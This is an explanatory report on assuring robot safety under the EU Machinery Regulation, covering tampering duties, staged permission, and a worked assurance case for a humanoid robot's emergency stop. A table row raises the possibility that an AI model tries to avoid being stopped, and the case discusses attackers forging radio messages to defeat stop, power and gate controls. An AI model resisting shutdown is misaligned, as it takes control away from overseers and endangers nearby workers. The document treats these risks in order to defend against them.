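The Machinery Regulation will make protection against tampering a legal duty for robots sold in the European Union. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to Murphy's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (2026). DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that manufacturers must follow the old directive until the day before, with no period in which they can choose between the two. Some older guides give 14 January, which IBF Solutions lists among the dates the European Union later corrected.

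Manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data from corruption and make sure that connecting another device to a machine doesn't create a hazard, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* says the law describes the result and leaves open how to achieve it. This allows flexibility but gives an evaluator no list of tests.

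A European standard, EN 50742, should provide some of the missing detail. Its draft covers accidental and intentional corruption that leads to a hazardous situation. IBF Solutions reports that the standard has reached a final draft, but its publication is not yet confirmed, and the legal duty begins in only about three months. The draft excludes the safety of a machine's control system, so a manufacturer could meet the standard and still need separate evidence that the emergency stop works. ISO's 2025 robot standard, which includes cybersecurity requirements, is already available.

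Under the regulation, the European Union keeps a list of machine types that must go through stricter assessment before sale. A type belongs on the list if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or, for new technologies, "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods". Uncertainty about how to assess a machine is therefore a legal reason to examine it more closely. The principle is sensible, but it applies to whole categories of machine and only after the European Commission has acted, so evaluators can't use it to decide whether a particular robot can start work next month.

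### Limiting use while the evidence comes in

A robot whose emergency stop has uncertain reliability may still be acceptable if a fence, a low speed or a supervisor keeps the consequences of a failure small. The owner can relax these limits as evidence accumulates that the stop works.

Eide and Holt describe a detailed version of this, in which permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. Permission starts as provisional. For a robot working near people in an institution such as a care home, it becomes "earned" after at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. A minor injury or near miss automatically suspends permission, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. Experience in a factory does not count towards permission for a care home, nor does care home experience count towards permission for a private house.

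Making permission this specific is a good idea because it prevents a manufacturer from using an easy site to justify a hard one. The hours are harder to defend, and Eide and Holt present them as unvalidated proposals. The permitted rate is one intervention in 400 hours, or 0.25 per 100 hours. But by the formula for failure-free hours, 400 hours without an intervention show only that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that it is below 0.25 would take 1,200 hours without an intervention.

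There may also be no emergency in those hours, which would leave the stop button untested. In Eide and Holt's procedure for problems, the robot secures what it is holding, announces its status, withdraws, notifies someone and waits. The robot's own software has to carry out all of these steps. An owner who adopts the scheme should add scheduled presses of the physical button.

Evidence can also come in stages before the robot starts work. Yang, Chen and colleagues list six, and the last column below applies them to an emergency stop:

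| Stage | What it mainly covers | What an evaluator can learn about the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and formal analysis | Requirements | What the robot must do after a press |
| Tests of the AI model alone | The model's behaviour | Whether the model tries to avoid being stopped |
| Simulation | The model and the control loop | Which positions make a fall likely |
| Software- or hardware-in-the-loop tests | The control loop and timing | How quickly the connected parts respond |
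| Controlled physical tests | The control loop, timing and physical contact | Whether this robot stops, and how far it travels |
| Small pilot | The control loop, timing, physical contact and experience in use | Whether staff reach the button in time |

The researchers expect evaluators to move back and forth between stages. A fall in the laboratory should lead to new simulated scenarios, and simulation should help choose the next physical tests. A robot should advance only when the evidence shows that the claim about it still holds under the more realistic conditions. They also warn against combining different kinds of evidence into a single score.

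Evaluators of automated vehicles use a similar mix of simulation, track tests, road tests and audits. Simulation covers far more traffic situations than anyone could stage, while a track test shows whether the actual car brakes for a dummy. Auditors check how the company finds and corrects its mistakes, which matters for errors too rare to appear in a practical number of tests. But an audit depends on honest records, and even a well-organised company can build a faulty emergency stop.

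Yang, Chen and colleagues regard driving as a useful but incomplete model for robots. A developer can define a car's operating limits mostly by roads, weather and speed, but a robot's limits must also cover its tools, loads and the people it touches. Robots also have no way to stop that is always safe, because a robot supporting a patient may cause harm if it halts immediately.

### A worked case: a humanoid in a fenced cell

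An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence attached to each claim. It suits a robot whose overall failure rate is unknown, because it shows how well the evidence supports each claim.

Suppose a company wants a humanoid like the Unitree G1 to carry small parts between two stations. It copies Ding and colleagues' stop chain but surrounds the cell with a fence. It also adds a switch between the robot's battery and motors, with its own radio receiver, so that someone outside can cut the power without using the robot's computer. The gate stays locked until the switch reports that the power is off. The company's main claim is that nobody will be hurt, even if the robot's software fails or an attacker takes control of it. Five smaller claims support this:

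| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot cannot reach anyone outside the fence, even by falling | Measurements of the fence, the robot's height and its reach | A test of whether the fence holds when the robot walks or falls into it |
| 2. Pressing the stop button brings the robot to a balanced standstill | Certified parts up to the robot, and 12 successful stops after lost communications | Button presses while the robot walks and carries parts, and failure data for its computer and balance software |
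| 3. The separate switch cuts the power whatever the software is doing | The wiring diagram, and tests with the robot hanging from a frame | Tests while the robot walks, including where it lands |
| 4. An attacker cannot defeat the stop, the switch or the gate lock | An inspection showing that the AI's computer has no connection to the switch or the lock | Protection against forged radio messages, and attacks by testers who can adapt their methods |
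| 5. The first four claims stay true in use | A maintenance plan with monthly test presses | Any record from this site, and a rule for retesting after updates |

The stop, the switch and the gate lock all rely on radio messages, so somebody who can forge those messages might defeat all three. The five protections are therefore not separate layers. No published standard for balancing robots yet sets a pass mark for claim 2 or claim 3.

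Requiring every claim to be true also makes a case fragile. Suppose experts are 90% confident in each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It could be as low as 50% if no two claims can be false together. A good case therefore relies on as few uncertain claims as possible.

The fence makes this possible for people outside it. If claim 1 is true and stays true, a failed stop may wreck the robot but can't hurt them. The company should therefore test the fence first, by driving the robot into it at full speed with its heaviest load and by pushing the robot over beside the panels. This is easier than proving that the balance software never fails. It also helps against tampering, because a fence that withstands the worst the robot can physically do will hold whether the cause is a fault or an attacker.

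The safety of a technician inside the fence depends on the other claims, and the evidence for them is poor. A failure rate as high as 22% is consistent with the 12 stops, none of which involved the button. A forged message could also unlock the gate while the robot still has power.

If the fence passes its tests, the company could reasonably let the robot work on these conditions:

- Nobody enters while the robot has power. Before anyone goes in, the robot parks in a support frame, a technician cuts the power from outside, and the technician checks that the robot has gone limp.
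- The robot carries only the parts and uses only the software version that the tests covered. Any update means repeating the affected tests.
- The cell stays off the company's main network until testers have attacked the radio link.
- The company doesn't describe the robot as safe to work beside.

More evidence could justify relaxing these conditions, but probably not quickly. If the company presses the button 300 times at the most difficult moments of the task and the robot never falls, the upper bound on the failure probability drops to 1%. For a technician who shares the cell and needs the stop once a week, that bound still allows a failure about every two years.
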